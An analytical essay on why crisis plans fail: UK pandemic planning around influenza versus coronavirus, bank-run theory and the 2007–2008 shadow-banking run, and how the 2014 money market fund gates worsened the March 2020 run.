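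In February 2017 a committee of ministers came close to repairing the strategy. It agreed that planners should describe pandemics with different characteristics and consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow a virus, and it asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission. But when a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up its work plan in April, it left out all three. The committee never met again, so it could not catch the omission. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials across government moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

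The smaller exercise, Alice, had taken place eight months before Cygnus. It dealt with MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012 that has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and ended with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had dealt with its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They also debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether to house people in hotels. Many of these questions became urgent when Covid-19 spread in 2020.

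The participants in Alice agreed on 12 actions, including a MERS test with a plan for scaling it up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but did not do so. Sir Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, said that officials had partly carried out some of them. They never wrote the paper on South Korea or planned for quarantine. The department also suspended separate work on how East Asian countries quarantined people, in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Councils, which would have had to carry out much of a quarantine, did not hear of Alice until the inquiry brought it to light in 2022.

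Together, the two exercises covered most of a Covid-19 scenario. Alice involved a coronavirus, contact tracing and quarantine, while Cygnus involved a disease that reached the whole country. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the findings together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Influenza was the only disease on that scale covered by an exercise in any of the four nations.

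### What was useful anyway

Some of the influenza work carried over to the Covid-19 response. By January 2020 officials had drafted a pandemic bill and done part of the planning for large numbers of deaths, both in response to Cygnus. The government had also paid for nine "hibernated" research contracts, studies designed in advance and kept ready to start when a new disease appears. It spent only about £3.8 million on them between 2009 and January 2020. They did not include the national survey of infections that scientists abroad later admired, and statisticians had to set it up from scratch.

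Protective equipment carried over less smoothly. Masks and gowns are useful against most respiratory diseases, and Wormald said the country as a whole never ran out of them, but he accepted that some places ran short and staff there had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said it had been difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly.

The preparations for leaving the European Union also helped, although they had nothing to do with disease. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said they had made the government "match fit" because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Dowden was defending the same operation that had interrupted the pandemic work, and Hallett gives more weight to the interruption. But spare staff, stocks of medicine and a bill ready for Parliament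 are useful in many kinds of emergency, just as the controllers' ability to land aircraft was useful on 11 September.

### The case for planning around influenza

The officials who chose influenza had good reasons. All five respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2010 were influenza, and the worst killed about 50 million people. Experts throughout the Western world advised that influenza posed the greatest threat of a large-scale health emergency. Whitty told the inquiry that it is still the largest predictable pathogen risk, and Hallett accepts this. She also thinks it was sensible to have one scenario for influenza and another for a small, deadly outbreak like SARS.

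Officials also intended the strategy for diseases other than influenza. The strategy stated that its plans could be adapted to a disease such as SARS, and that planners should prepare for a wide range of scenarios beyond the reasonable worst case. People in the health department shortened this to "ready for flu, ready for anything".

Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She said that no government could plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. She thought it made more sense to use risk assessment to identify what the country should be able to do, and then adapt quickly. Several witnesses and departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

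The "black swan" claim is the weakest part of the defence. Two new coronaviruses, which cause SARS and MERS, had led to deadly outbreaks in the ten years from 2002. In 2017 the World Health Organization put both diseases on its list of those that urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. In 2003 Dr Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology in the public health laboratories, warned that Britain should not assume it could control another SARS outbreak. He asked for local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. A coronavirus may even have caused an earlier pandemic, the so-called Russian flu of 1889–94.

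Hallett concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. Her claim is modest, because planners could have foreseen one without knowing when it would come or thinking it more likely than an influenza pandemic. They only needed to notice that nothing ruled it out. It is still fair to make some allowance for hindsight. Before 2020, new coronaviruses had either died out or spread poorly between people, and an adviser who cited SARS to request money for mass testing would have struggled to persuade the Treasury.

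The argument that the strategy could be adapted is better, but in 2020 the government dropped the strategy instead of adapting it. Woolhouse, who had shared the worry about influenza, said the idea that a response to influenza would suit another respiratory virus "did not work out well in practice". Staff can adapt a tracing system built for one disease to another, but only if they already have one. Nobody had checked beforehand which parts of the influenza plan would work for other diseases, and the health department did not revise the strategy in the eight years after it came out.

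Hammond's point about capacity is stronger. Her unit was small and had to drop work whenever an emergency came up. Most of the actions from Cygnus were unfinished more than three years later, so if the department had written a coronavirus pandemic into the 2019 assessment, it might have let the resulting actions lapse too. But her proposal to identify the abilities the country needed and adapt them depends heavily on the scenarios, because officials use them to work out which abilities to develop. South Korea and Taiwan, which had learned from MERS and SARS, could test and trace quickly in early 2020. If the assessment had included a coronavirus scenario, British officials would at least have had to explain why the UK could not do the same.

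### What the Inquiry recommended and what changed

Hallett recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and instead assess a wider range, covering the different kinds of risk and the spread within each kind. For pandemics, planners should start from the characteristics of possible pathogens, such as how they spread, and produce scenarios with case fatality ratios (the share of known cases that die) from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent or more. For each scenario they would set out the possible responses, with likely benefits and side effects, so that ministers could think about the choices before having to make them.

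She also wants officials to give less weight to likelihood when they decide what to prepare for, as the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government in 2021. Sir Oliver Letwin, the minister who oversaw resilience until 2016, told the inquiry that focusing on likelihood had been a mistake, because very unlikely events can still have huge effects. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, the former cabinet secretary, said the government was also slow to act in early 2020 because it was too focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

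Planners still have to consider likelihood, because they could invent scenarios forever. But a more useful test for adding a scenario is whether it would require something the existing ones do not. In 2019, a second influenza scenario with 700,000 deaths would have added almost nothing, whereas a coronavirus pandemic would have added mass testing, large-scale tracing, quarantine and an economic plan to support people through it. Whitty and Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, both argued for keeping general abilities ready rather than writing a finished plan for each disease.

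Other recommendations say that, after choosing scenarios, governments should reassess their emergency strategy at least every three years. They should also hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least as often that simulates a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves. They should publish the findings within three months of the exercise and a plan of action within six. Under these rules, the public could have seen that officials had left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned.

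The government had made some changes before Hallett reported in July 2024. In 2021 it replaced its board for influenza readiness with one for pandemic diseases in general, and the 2022 risk assessment had broader scenarios for pandemics and new infections. A 2023 biological security strategy promised regular exercises and a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor emerging threats. Hallett welcomed these steps but found them vague, with too few deadlines, and the 2011 Strategy was still unchanged when she reported. In her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she gave the responsible bodies six months to set out how they would respond.

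The UK Covid-19 Inquiry held hearings until March 2026, and its later reports deal with the response to the pandemic. One of them, on the health service, is relevant to the old habit of planning to cope. Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* reports Hallett's finding that hospitals "came close to collapse" and "coped but only just". The influenza scenario had called for hospitals to absorb far more deaths than Covid-19 caused, so the country had not prepared well enough even to cope. After the inquiry's report, James Telfer, of a group representing bereaved families, said the health service was in a worse position to face a pandemic than it had been six years earlier. Whitehall's new scenarios do not by themselves add hospital beds, and Telfer wanted those in power to make restoring the health service's capacity a priority.

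## Deciding what a safeguard covers: bank runs and 2007–2008

Unlike the British officials who had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, American financial regulators had prepared for the right kind of crisis, a bank run. They had guarded against bank runs since the 1930s, and Gorton and Metrick, in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, count about 75 years without a financial panic after that, the longest such period since the country's founding. But the protection covered banks and their depositors. By 2007 a large part of American lending depended on firms and funds that did much the same work as banks without being banks, and the run of 2007–2008 started among them.

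Planners who choose the right scenario can therefore still fail by protecting the wrong institutions. To decide which ones to protect, they need to work out what makes a bank fragile, because any firm with the same weakness can suffer the same kind of run.

### Why banks can suffer runs

A bank's loans last for years, but its depositors can withdraw their money at any time. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, calls this a mismatch of liquidity because depositors can turn their claims into cash much faster than the bank can turn its loans into cash. Diamond and Dybvig modeled the problem in their 1983 paper, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, and economists still use their model.

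Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. They know that 20 of them will need their money after one year, but not which 20. The bank puts all $100 into projects that pay back $2 for every dollar after two years, or only $1 if the bank ends them after one. People who invested alone would get $1 if they needed the money early and $2 if they could wait. The bank can instead offer $1.25 after one year or a share of what is left after two, which cautious people would prefer.

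If only the 20 people who need the money withdraw it, everything works:

- 20 × $1.25 = $25 paid out after one year
- $75 left in the projects × 2 = $150 after two years
- $150 ÷ 80 = $1.875 for each person who waited

Now suppose the other 80 come to believe that everyone is about to withdraw. The bank can raise $100 by ending every project, which pays 80 people $1.25 each and leaves the last 20 with nothing. Anyone who expects this has reason to hurry to the front of the queue, even if they don't need the money. With these numbers, waiting becomes worse than withdrawing once more than 60 people withdraw. At exactly 60, the bank pays out $75, the remaining $25 grows to $50, and the 40 people who waited get $1.25 each, the same as those who withdrew.

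The same bank with the same loans can survive or collapse depending on what its depositors expect one another to do. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, runs also do real damage, because to raise $100 the bank has to end projects that would have paid $200.

Deposit insurance stops such a run by removing the reason for it. If the government guarantees the deposits, people who don't need their money lose nothing by waiting, however many others withdraw. In the model, the government never has to pay, because nobody runs. Central bank lending instead gives the bank cash to meet withdrawals. If all 100 people demanded their $1.25, the bank could borrow the $125 it owed against projects that will pay $200, instead of ending them. According to Gorton and Metrick, the United States introduced both protections for its banks in the 1930s, and runs by ordinary depositors stopped being a regular feature of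 American banking.

Both remedies seem to have no drawbacks in the example because the bank is sound, but real loans can go bad. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, notes in its account of the model that insurance also lets a bank take excessive risks, since it knows that a risky investment won't set off a run. Governments therefore charge banks for insurance, supervise them and limit what they cover. Before the crisis, American deposit insurance covered up to $100,000 per account, and the Federal Reserve's regular emergency lending was limited to firms that met the legal definition of a deposit-taking institution.

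### How lending moved outside the protection

A $100,000 limit on deposit insurance is enough for most households, but it protects almost none of a company's $50 million in cash. Pension funds, state governments and large companies wanted somewhere safe to keep money that they might need the next day. The institutions and contracts now called shadow banking grew up partly to serve them. Like banks, they turned short-term funds into long-term loans, but with little or no regulation.

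Money market funds buy safe short-term debt and aim to keep every share worth exactly $1, so that investors can treat the shares like money in a bank account. They began as a way around legal ceilings on the interest that banks could pay, and their assets grew from $76.4 billion in 1980 to $3.8 trillion in 2008. The funds almost always kept the $1 promise in the decades before the crisis, and Gorton and Metrick think investors came to see it as equivalent to insurance, although no insurer guaranteed it.

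A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. A borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more, and the difference is the interest. The lender usually pays less than the bond is worth, and this gap is called the haircut. If the lender pays $95 for a bond worth $100, the haircut is 5 per cent. If the borrower fails, American law lets the lender sell the bond at once without waiting for a bankruptcy court. The main borrowers were dealers, firms such as Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers that trade securities for clients and for themselves. By 2007 the big Wall Street investment banks financed about half their assets this way.

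Asset-backed commercial paper is short-term debt issued by a company that exists only to hold loans and bonds. Usually a commercial bank sets up the company and promises to lend to it if investors stop buying its paper. The bank earns money from the arrangement while keeping the assets off its own books.

All three relied on securitisation, in which a lender sells thousands of loans to a separate legal entity that issues bonds backed by them. The entity divides the bonds into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, so rating agencies could give the top layer their highest rating even when the underlying loans were risky.

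One dollar can show how the parts fit together:

1. A company treasurer with $50 million in cash buys a $1 share in a money market fund.
2. The fund lends the dollar overnight to a dealer, and takes mortgage bonds worth about $1.05 as security.
3. The dealer has used borrowed money like this to buy the bonds from an entity that holds thousands of home loans.
4. The entity has passed the money to the mortgage lender, who has lent it to a family buying a house.

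The fund could also have bought commercial paper from a bank's off-the-books company that held similar bonds. Either way, the treasurer can ask for the dollar back tomorrow, while the family will repay it over 30 years. Diamond and Dybvig's bank has the same mismatch, but here it is spread over several firms. If the treasurer withdraws, the fund may not renew its loan to the dealer. If it doesn't, the dealer has to find another lender or sell the bonds.

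*Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2009) shows that this system had its own version of each of a bank's protections. The haircut did the job of a bank's reserves, and the bonds that lenders held as security did the job of deposit insurance. The bonds protect a lender well when one dealer fails and markets are calm, because the lender can sell them for what they are worth. They protect much less well when many lenders fear having to sell the same bonds at once, because mortgage bonds, unlike a government guarantee, may lose value in a panic.

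### How a haircut becomes a run

Depositors run on a bank by withdrawing their money, but repo lenders can run by lending less against the same securities. With a haircut (the gap between the securities' value and the loan) of zero, $100 of securities supports $100 of borrowing. If the haircut rises to 20 per cent, the same securities support only $80, and the dealer has to find $20 elsewhere or sell assets. Gorton and Metrick calculate that in a $10 trillion market, a rise from zero to 20 per cent leaves borrowers $2 trillion short.

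A dealer that can't raise new money has to sell bonds worth far more than its shortfall. Suppose it has $5 of its own and the haircut is 5 per cent. It can borrow $95 and hold $100 of bonds. If the haircut rises to 20 per cent, its $5 supports only $25 of bonds, with $20 borrowed, so it must sell $75. If many dealers sell together, the falling prices reduce the money they have left and lead lenders to raise haircuts again.

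The trouble in 2007 began with subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit or little proof of income. Lenders made about $2.5 trillion of them between 2001 and 2006. Insuring a set of the riskier subprime bonds against default cost about 1.5 per cent a year in January 2007 and more than 17 per cent by the end of July. Banks remained calm about lending to one another until the last week of July. The extra interest they charged each other on three-month loans, over the expected overnight rate, had been steady at about 0.08 percentage points. It reached 0.40 on 9 August 2007 and 0.96 on 10 September 2007, then rose to 3.64 after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

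Gorton and Metrick studied how losses on subprime mortgages could spread to bonds unrelated to housing, using prices for 392 securitised bonds and related assets. The premium investors demanded on top-rated bonds backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans moved with a measure of stress in lending between banks, and showed no clear relation to a measure of conditions in the subprime market. Gorton and Metrick think nobody knew which firms held the subprime losses, so lenders became afraid of firms in general and of any collateral they might have to sell. They describe these results as correlations, because the markets deteriorated at about the same time.

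Their evidence for a run on repo is an index of haircuts, which rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008. The figures came from one dealer's trades with other dealers and covered nine classes of security, such as corporate bonds and mortgage-backed bonds. The index weighted each class equally because no data on trading volumes existed. A class that lenders stopped accepting counted as a haircut of 100 per cent.

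That last rule has a large effect on the index. Three of the nine classes dropped out of the market during the crisis. If all three had gone by the peak, they contributed 33 points to the average, and the haircuts on the other six averaged about 25 per cent. Counting a vanished market as a complete withdrawal is reasonable, but an average that ignores the size of each market can't show how much money left.

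### How big was the run on repo?

In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) measured repo funding using about 16,000 repos from the regulatory filings of the 20 largest groups of money market funds, along with survey data on securities lenders. Securities lenders lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive in return. Together, money market funds and securities lenders supplied more than half of the repo money coming into shadow banking from outside. The study then compared repo with other short-term funding for securitised bonds without government backing.

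| Short-term funding of private asset-backed securities ($ billion) | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | 1,173 | 511 | −662 |
| Bonds held directly by money funds and securities lenders | 745 | 175 | −570 |
| Repo from money funds and securities lenders | 196 | 14 | −182 |
| Total | 2,113 | 700 | −1,413 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Repo against these bonds almost disappeared, as one would expect in a run, but it accounted for only about 13 per cent of the money lost. Commercial paper lost far more, and lost it in the summer of 2007, while repo against these bonds kept growing until Bear Stearns, a large dealer, collapsed in March 2008.

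The haircuts were different too. Money market funds raised theirs on private securities from 3 or 4 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. These funds mostly lend through tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank stands between lender and borrower and holds the collateral. Dealers mostly lend to each other and to hedge funds through bilateral repo, which has no such intermediary and is where Gorton and Metrick's haircuts came from. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2010), in *The tri-party repo market before the 2010 reforms*, also found haircuts and funding surprisingly stable in the tri-party market from July 2008, with few signs of stress at any dealer except Lehman. They suspect that runs in this market come suddenly, like bank runs, because lenders stop lending without first raising haircuts. A regulator watching tri-party haircuts might therefore have had no warning of a run.

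Krishnamurthy and colleagues find that the loss of repo funding was small overall but fell heavily on a few firms. Before Bear Stearns collapsed, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup each got close to half of their repo money from money market funds against private securities, while several other banks got almost none that way. Lenders were mostly avoiding the collateral rather than the firms. Morgan Stanley was among the dealers that investors thought most likely to fail in September 2008, yet it borrowed more than before against government-backed bonds.

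ICMA, a trade body for the international bond and repo markets, goes further and calls Gorton and Metrick's model fundamentally flawed because the index relies on data from a single anonymous dealer and leaves out US government bonds, the largest pool of repo collateral. By its own estimate, higher haircuts in Europe reduced the value of collateral by less than 3 per cent, while the repo market there shrank by 28 per cent between June 2007 and June 2009. Haircuts therefore can't explain most of the fall in Europe. ICMA has a stake in the argument because it represents firms that would have to obey any minimum haircut, an idea it traces to Gorton and Metrick's work. It also overstates how narrow the index is, since the index includes ordinary corporate bonds as well as complicated securities. But it is right that the index alone can't support a claim about the whole financial system.

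Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020), in *Who Ran on Repo?*, reply that Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied the lenders who were easiest to observe. Money market funds increased their repo lending during the crisis, from $435 billion to $578 billion. But in a 2004 survey of dealers, these funds accounted for only about 2 per cent of bilateral repo, where hedge funds and foreign investors were much more important. The Federal Reserve's national accounts show $632 billion more reported repo borrowing than lending in mid-2007, but only $63 billion more by early 2009. Gorton and colleagues infer that the lenders missing from the accounts were mostly unregulated and had run. Net repo funding to American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion, more than half of its pre-crisis total.

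The missing lenders may not have existed. Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2013), in *Interpreting Repo Statistics in the Flow of Funds Accounts*, had already traced much of the gap to the way the accounts treat banks that both borrow and lend. They estimated that this exaggerated the fall in banks' net repo funding by about $300 billion between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008. The 2020 paper used a later version of the accounts and measured a slightly different period, so this correction can't simply be subtracted from its figure. If the whole correction still applied, the fall would be nearer $600 billion, which is still a very large loss of funding.

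Repo is also hard to measure because the same dollar can be lent several times. Suppose a money market fund lends $1 to a dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund. Adding up the loans gives $3, although the money market fund supplied only $1. If the first dealer then lends to the hedge fund directly, total repo falls by $1 even though nobody has withdrawn any money.

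Copeland and Martin (2021), in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis*, had data on both parts of the market, though only for the second half of 2008. They found that dealers' repo fell by about $800 billion around the time of Lehman's bankruptcy, and that more than half of the fall was in repo backed by US government bonds, the safest collateral. A simple run would have pushed lenders towards those bonds, as happened where dealers used repo only to raise cash. But Treasury-backed repo fell in the bilateral market, where dealers also use it to obtain particular bonds for their clients, and the fall had no clear connection with how risky each dealer looked. Copeland and Martin conclude that the fall in repo was not wholly a run, because dealers were also cutting back their own trading.

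Their data begin almost a year after the panic in commercial paper, so they can't settle what happened in 2007. They do help with a dispute over the relative sizes of tri-party and bilateral repo. ICMA says tri-party repo may have been almost two-thirds of the American market, while the 2004 survey found that bilateral repo was three times as large as tri-party. In the summer of 2008, the large dealers that Copeland and Martin studied borrowed about $2.1 trillion through tri-party repo and $2.6 trillion through bilateral repo, so looking at only one type would miss about half of their repo borrowing.

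The evidence supports a run on short-term funding for private securities, with commercial paper losing the most funding. Repo lenders also ran from such collateral, which hurt several of the most important dealers. The original claim that repo was at the centre of the whole crisis remains unproven and probably always will, because many bilateral loans were not recorded at the time. This uncertainty matters to planners because each account puts the gap in protection in a different place. Commercial banks had promised to support commercial paper, so the run on it came back to them, and supervisors could have added up those promises. A run by hedge funds and offshore investors would have involved lenders who reported to nobody.

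### Extending protection during the crisis

The Federal Reserve responded by lending to more kinds of firm against more kinds of collateral. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) describes three of its programmes, including the Term Auction Facility. This opened in December 2007 and auctioned loans of 28 or 84 days, but only to institutions that took deposits. American dealers could not use it, but foreign banks with American affiliates could, and they took 58 per cent of the lending.

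The dealers had to wait until 11 March 2008, when the Federal Reserve announced the Term Securities Lending Facility. It would lend them US government bonds in exchange for mortgage bonds and other securities that were harder to borrow against. Bear Stearns agreed to be sold to JPMorgan Chase on 16 March, before the facility's first auction on 27 March. Also on 16 March, the Federal Reserve announced the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which offered dealers overnight cash loans much like those it had long made to banks. On 14 September, the day before Lehman's bankruptcy, it widened the cash facility to accept anything that dealers could use as collateral in tri-party repo. It also widened the securities facility around then, but only to investment-grade securities.

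Lending peaked at nearly $500 billion in the first programme, nearly $250 billion in the second and over $150 billion in the third. Gorton and colleagues matched the collateral that firms pledged to the Federal Reserve with haircuts in the private market. After Lehman failed, a ten-point rise in the haircut on one kind of security would have led Goldman Sachs to pledge about $2.5 billion more of it to the securities programme in a week. This is some of the best evidence that haircuts mattered, because it shows dealers looking for replacement money when private lenders offered less. The link between haircuts and pledged collateral was weaker for the overnight cash programme.

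Some firms avoided help because asking for it made them look weak. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that Lehman did not borrow from the dealer facility in the week before its bankruptcy. On 16 September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, announced that its shares were worth less than $1. Investors began to pull out of similar funds, and the government responded with an explicit guarantee. The Federal Reserve also began to buy commercial paper, including $117 billion of asset-backed paper by early 2009. On 22 September Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent dealers, became bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

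Within about nine months, the authorities extended some form of public protection to dealers, money market funds and commercial paper. They had to do so after lenders had started to run, when a guarantee costs more and firms may already be impossible to save. They had not agreed in advance which firms they would rescue or what those firms would pay.

### Who had seen the danger

Economists had understood the mechanism since 1983, and it isn't specific to firms called banks. The 1983 model was also well known. In 2010 the economist Edward Simpson Prescott called it a workhorse of the previous 25 years of banking research, as quoted on the Olin Blog (2017) of Washington University's business school.

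A run had already happened outside the banks in 1970, when the railway company Penn Central failed and investors stopped buying commercial paper. Krishnamurthy and colleagues recount that the market then adopted credit ratings and backup loans from banks as standard practice. These remedies suited ordinary companies whose investors had panicked. By 2007, banks had made similar promises to back more than a trillion dollars of asset-backed commercial paper. When investors stopped buying it, the banks had to take back the assets, along with any losses on them.

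Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave the most specific warning in August 2005, at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which ones had them, banks could stop lending to each other and a full financial crisis could follow. Prominent people in the audience thought he was too pessimistic. Gorton and Metrick think that what happened two years later was close to what he described.

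Regulators who had taken the warning seriously would have had trouble acting on it. The government collected repo data only from the largest dealers, and Gorton and colleagues write in their 2018 paper that governments had stopped tracking some of the relevant markets. The most detailed data on who lent to dealers came from a 2004 industry survey, which put the whole market for borrowing against securities at $7.8 trillion. The market's size was therefore public two years before the panic, but nobody was responsible for asking what would protect it in a run.

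### Where the boundary should run

Deposit insurance and central-bank lending mostly worked as intended. The panic began outside the insured banks, and commercial banks as a group grew during the crisis while dealers shrank. Banks that had to take back assets from their off-the-books companies could borrow from the Federal Reserve to pay for them, so they suffered more from the losses than from a lack of cash. Larger versions of these safeguards would not have helped much. A treasurer with $50 million would still have wanted a money market fund if Congress had doubled the insurance limit to $200,000.

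The safeguards depended on the assumption that any institution vulnerable to runs would legally be a bank. This was reasonable in 1934, but the safeguards themselves helped make it false, because people with cash above the insurance limit needed somewhere else to put it and banks could gain by moving assets to places with lighter rules. France had intended its forts to push a German attack into Belgium and kept an army ready to meet it there, whereas American regulators had not meant to push large deposits out of the banks and had prepared no protection for them elsewhere.

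Coverage based on what firms do would have lasted better. Supervisors could have asked whether any new kind of firm, whatever its legal category, promised people their cash at short notice while holding assets that it couldn't sell quickly without a loss. Dealers financed by overnight repo did this, as did the companies that issued asset-backed commercial paper and, less obviously, money market funds.

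Governments shouldn't necessarily insure all such firms. Wider insurance would give more firms a reason to take risks at public expense, and strict rules could push the same business somewhere even harder to see. Gorton and Metrick propose treating each part of shadow banking differently. Money market funds would choose between paying for insurance and giving up the promise of $1 a share. Repo would have no insurance, but regulators would set minimum haircuts and decide which bonds borrowers could use as collateral. Lenders who broke the rules would lose the right to sell collateral immediately when a borrower goes bankrupt. Repo lenders value this right so highly that Gorton and Metrick expect them to accept regulation to keep it.

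Money market funds are the most awkward case because the government has already guaranteed them once. Gorton and Metrick doubt that investors would believe a later promise to let the funds fail. Investors can now expect a rescue that the funds have never paid for, so the funds can undercut banks that pay for insurance and draw more cash outside the insured system.

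## Revising a plan after a crisis

In September 2008 the American government guaranteed money market funds, and it then had to work out how to avoid doing so again. Any country faces a similar task after a crisis. It has learned about its weaknesses, and the public will support changes they would have refused a year earlier. But a reform that follows the details of the last crisis too closely may be useless in the next one, or even make it worse.

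### A rule that rewarded leaving first

In the 2008 run, investors pulled money out of prime funds, the money market funds that buy private short-term debt, while funds that hold only government debt took in money. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, required prime funds to keep at least 30 per cent of their assets in "weekly liquid assets", meaning cash, US government bonds and anything else that turns into cash within a week.

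In July 2014 the SEC voted three to two to add more rules, which took effect in October 2016. Institutional prime funds, which serve companies and other organisations, had to let their share price move with the value of their holdings instead of fixing it at $1. If any prime fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of its total assets, its board could charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on withdrawals and could also block them for up to ten business days, which the industry called closing a gate. Every fund had to publish this percentage on its website each day.

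The SEC wanted to give investors time to cool off. A fund with a closed gate would not have to sell its assets in a panic, and a fee would make investors who left pay the cost of their withdrawals.

Companies keep money in these funds to pay wages and bills, so being locked out for ten business days can hurt them more than a small loss. Suppose a fund has $100 million, including $37 million in weekly liquid assets, which it uses to pay investors who withdraw. After $10 million of withdrawals, it has $90 million, of which $27 million, or exactly 30 per cent, is in weekly liquid assets. The fund still has plenty of cash, but the next withdrawal will take it below 30 per cent, and the board may then close the gate. Anyone who expects others to take out $10 million will therefore want to be among them. Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model hurry because the bank may run out of money, but these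 investors have a reason to hurry long before that.

Economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Padua had described this danger before the SEC voted. In *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014) modelled a fund in which a few investors learn early that its investments have become riskier, and find out a little later whether those investments have gone bad.

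- If the fund can't restrict withdrawals, these investors wait. Good news will earn them a return, and after bad news they can still get all their money out, because there are few enough of them for the fund to pay in full.
- If the fund can close a gate, bad news may leave them trapped with a share of the losses. So they leave at once, before anyone knows whether there are any losses.

The investors are right to take the threat seriously. Once the news is bad, closing the gate is often the best thing a board can do for its own investors, and the board has no reason to consider the harm to other funds.

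Cipriani and colleagues repeated the warning on the New York Fed's blog in August 2014, a few weeks after the vote. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, replied in *"Preemptive Runs" and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* that theory and practice often differ. A reader commenting on the blog post made a better objection. The new rules also let share prices float, which the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks had said would reduce the risk of runs, so a fund might never need its gate. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, shared the economists' worry and said that gates "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem".

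### The run of March 2020

The test came when Covid-19 reached the United States and Europe. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30 per cent of the funds' assets, in the two weeks from 9 March 2020. No fund charged a fee or closed a gate at any point.

Li and colleagues found that during the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation lower than another's lost about one percentage point more of its assets each day, a third of the average daily loss. Withdrawals also sped up as a fund approached the 30 per cent line. Two findings suggest that investors were reacting to the gates and not just to low liquidity. The share of assets that a fund could turn into cash within a day made no difference to withdrawals, although it should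 matter most to investors who want their money the next day. The economists also report, in a summary for VoxEU, that they found no link between liquidity and withdrawals in the 2008 run, which was about as fast and as large but happened before the gates were introduced.

Withdrawals use up a fund's liquid assets, so low liquidity can be a result of a run as well as a cause. To account for this, *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) uses each fund's average liquidity in the last three months of 2019. Funds that were ten points less liquid in those months lost 1.1 percentage points more of their assets per day the following March, or about 20 points over the 20 days of the run.

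They also compared dollar funds based in Europe, mostly in Ireland and Luxembourg. European rules let 20 of these funds use gates and fees and barred another nine, though both groups sold to institutions. The nine without gates lost 1.3 percentage points less per day than the other European funds, and 2.2 points less than American institutional funds. This is the best evidence against the gates, because the funds without them were allowed to hold half as much in weekly liquid assets, which should have made them more fragile. But the comparison group is small, with nine funds holding $49 billion between them.

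Ordinary savers, by contrast, withdrew from retail prime funds regardless of how close a fund was to the line, and these funds lost about 11 per cent of their assets. Cipriani and La Spada think savers were copying the institutions. Retail funds lost 13 per cent if the company running them also ran institutional prime funds, and only 2 per cent if it didn't.

Fund managers also reacted to the 30 per cent line. According to the SEC, they had an incentive to sell longer-term debt into a nearly frozen market to keep their liquid assets above it. The 2014 rule had made them afraid to use the reserve that the 2010 rule gave them for a run. One fund that fell below the line did not charge a withdrawal fee or suspend withdrawals, but investors kept taking money out, and in July it decided to close.

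On 18 March the Federal Reserve intervened again, announcing loans for banks that bought assets from the funds. The lending peaked at just over $50 billion.

The gates were not the only cause of the run. Investors everywhere wanted cash that month, and the 2008 run had been about as large without any gates. The new rules failed to stop the run and very probably made it worse at funds close to the threshold, but it is harder to say how large the run would have been without them.

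In July 2023 the SEC (2023) abolished the gates and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50 per cent. If more than 5 per cent of an institutional prime fund's assets leave in a day, the fund must now estimate the cost of selling a slice of everything it holds, and charge that cost to the investors leaving if it exceeds 0.01 per cent.

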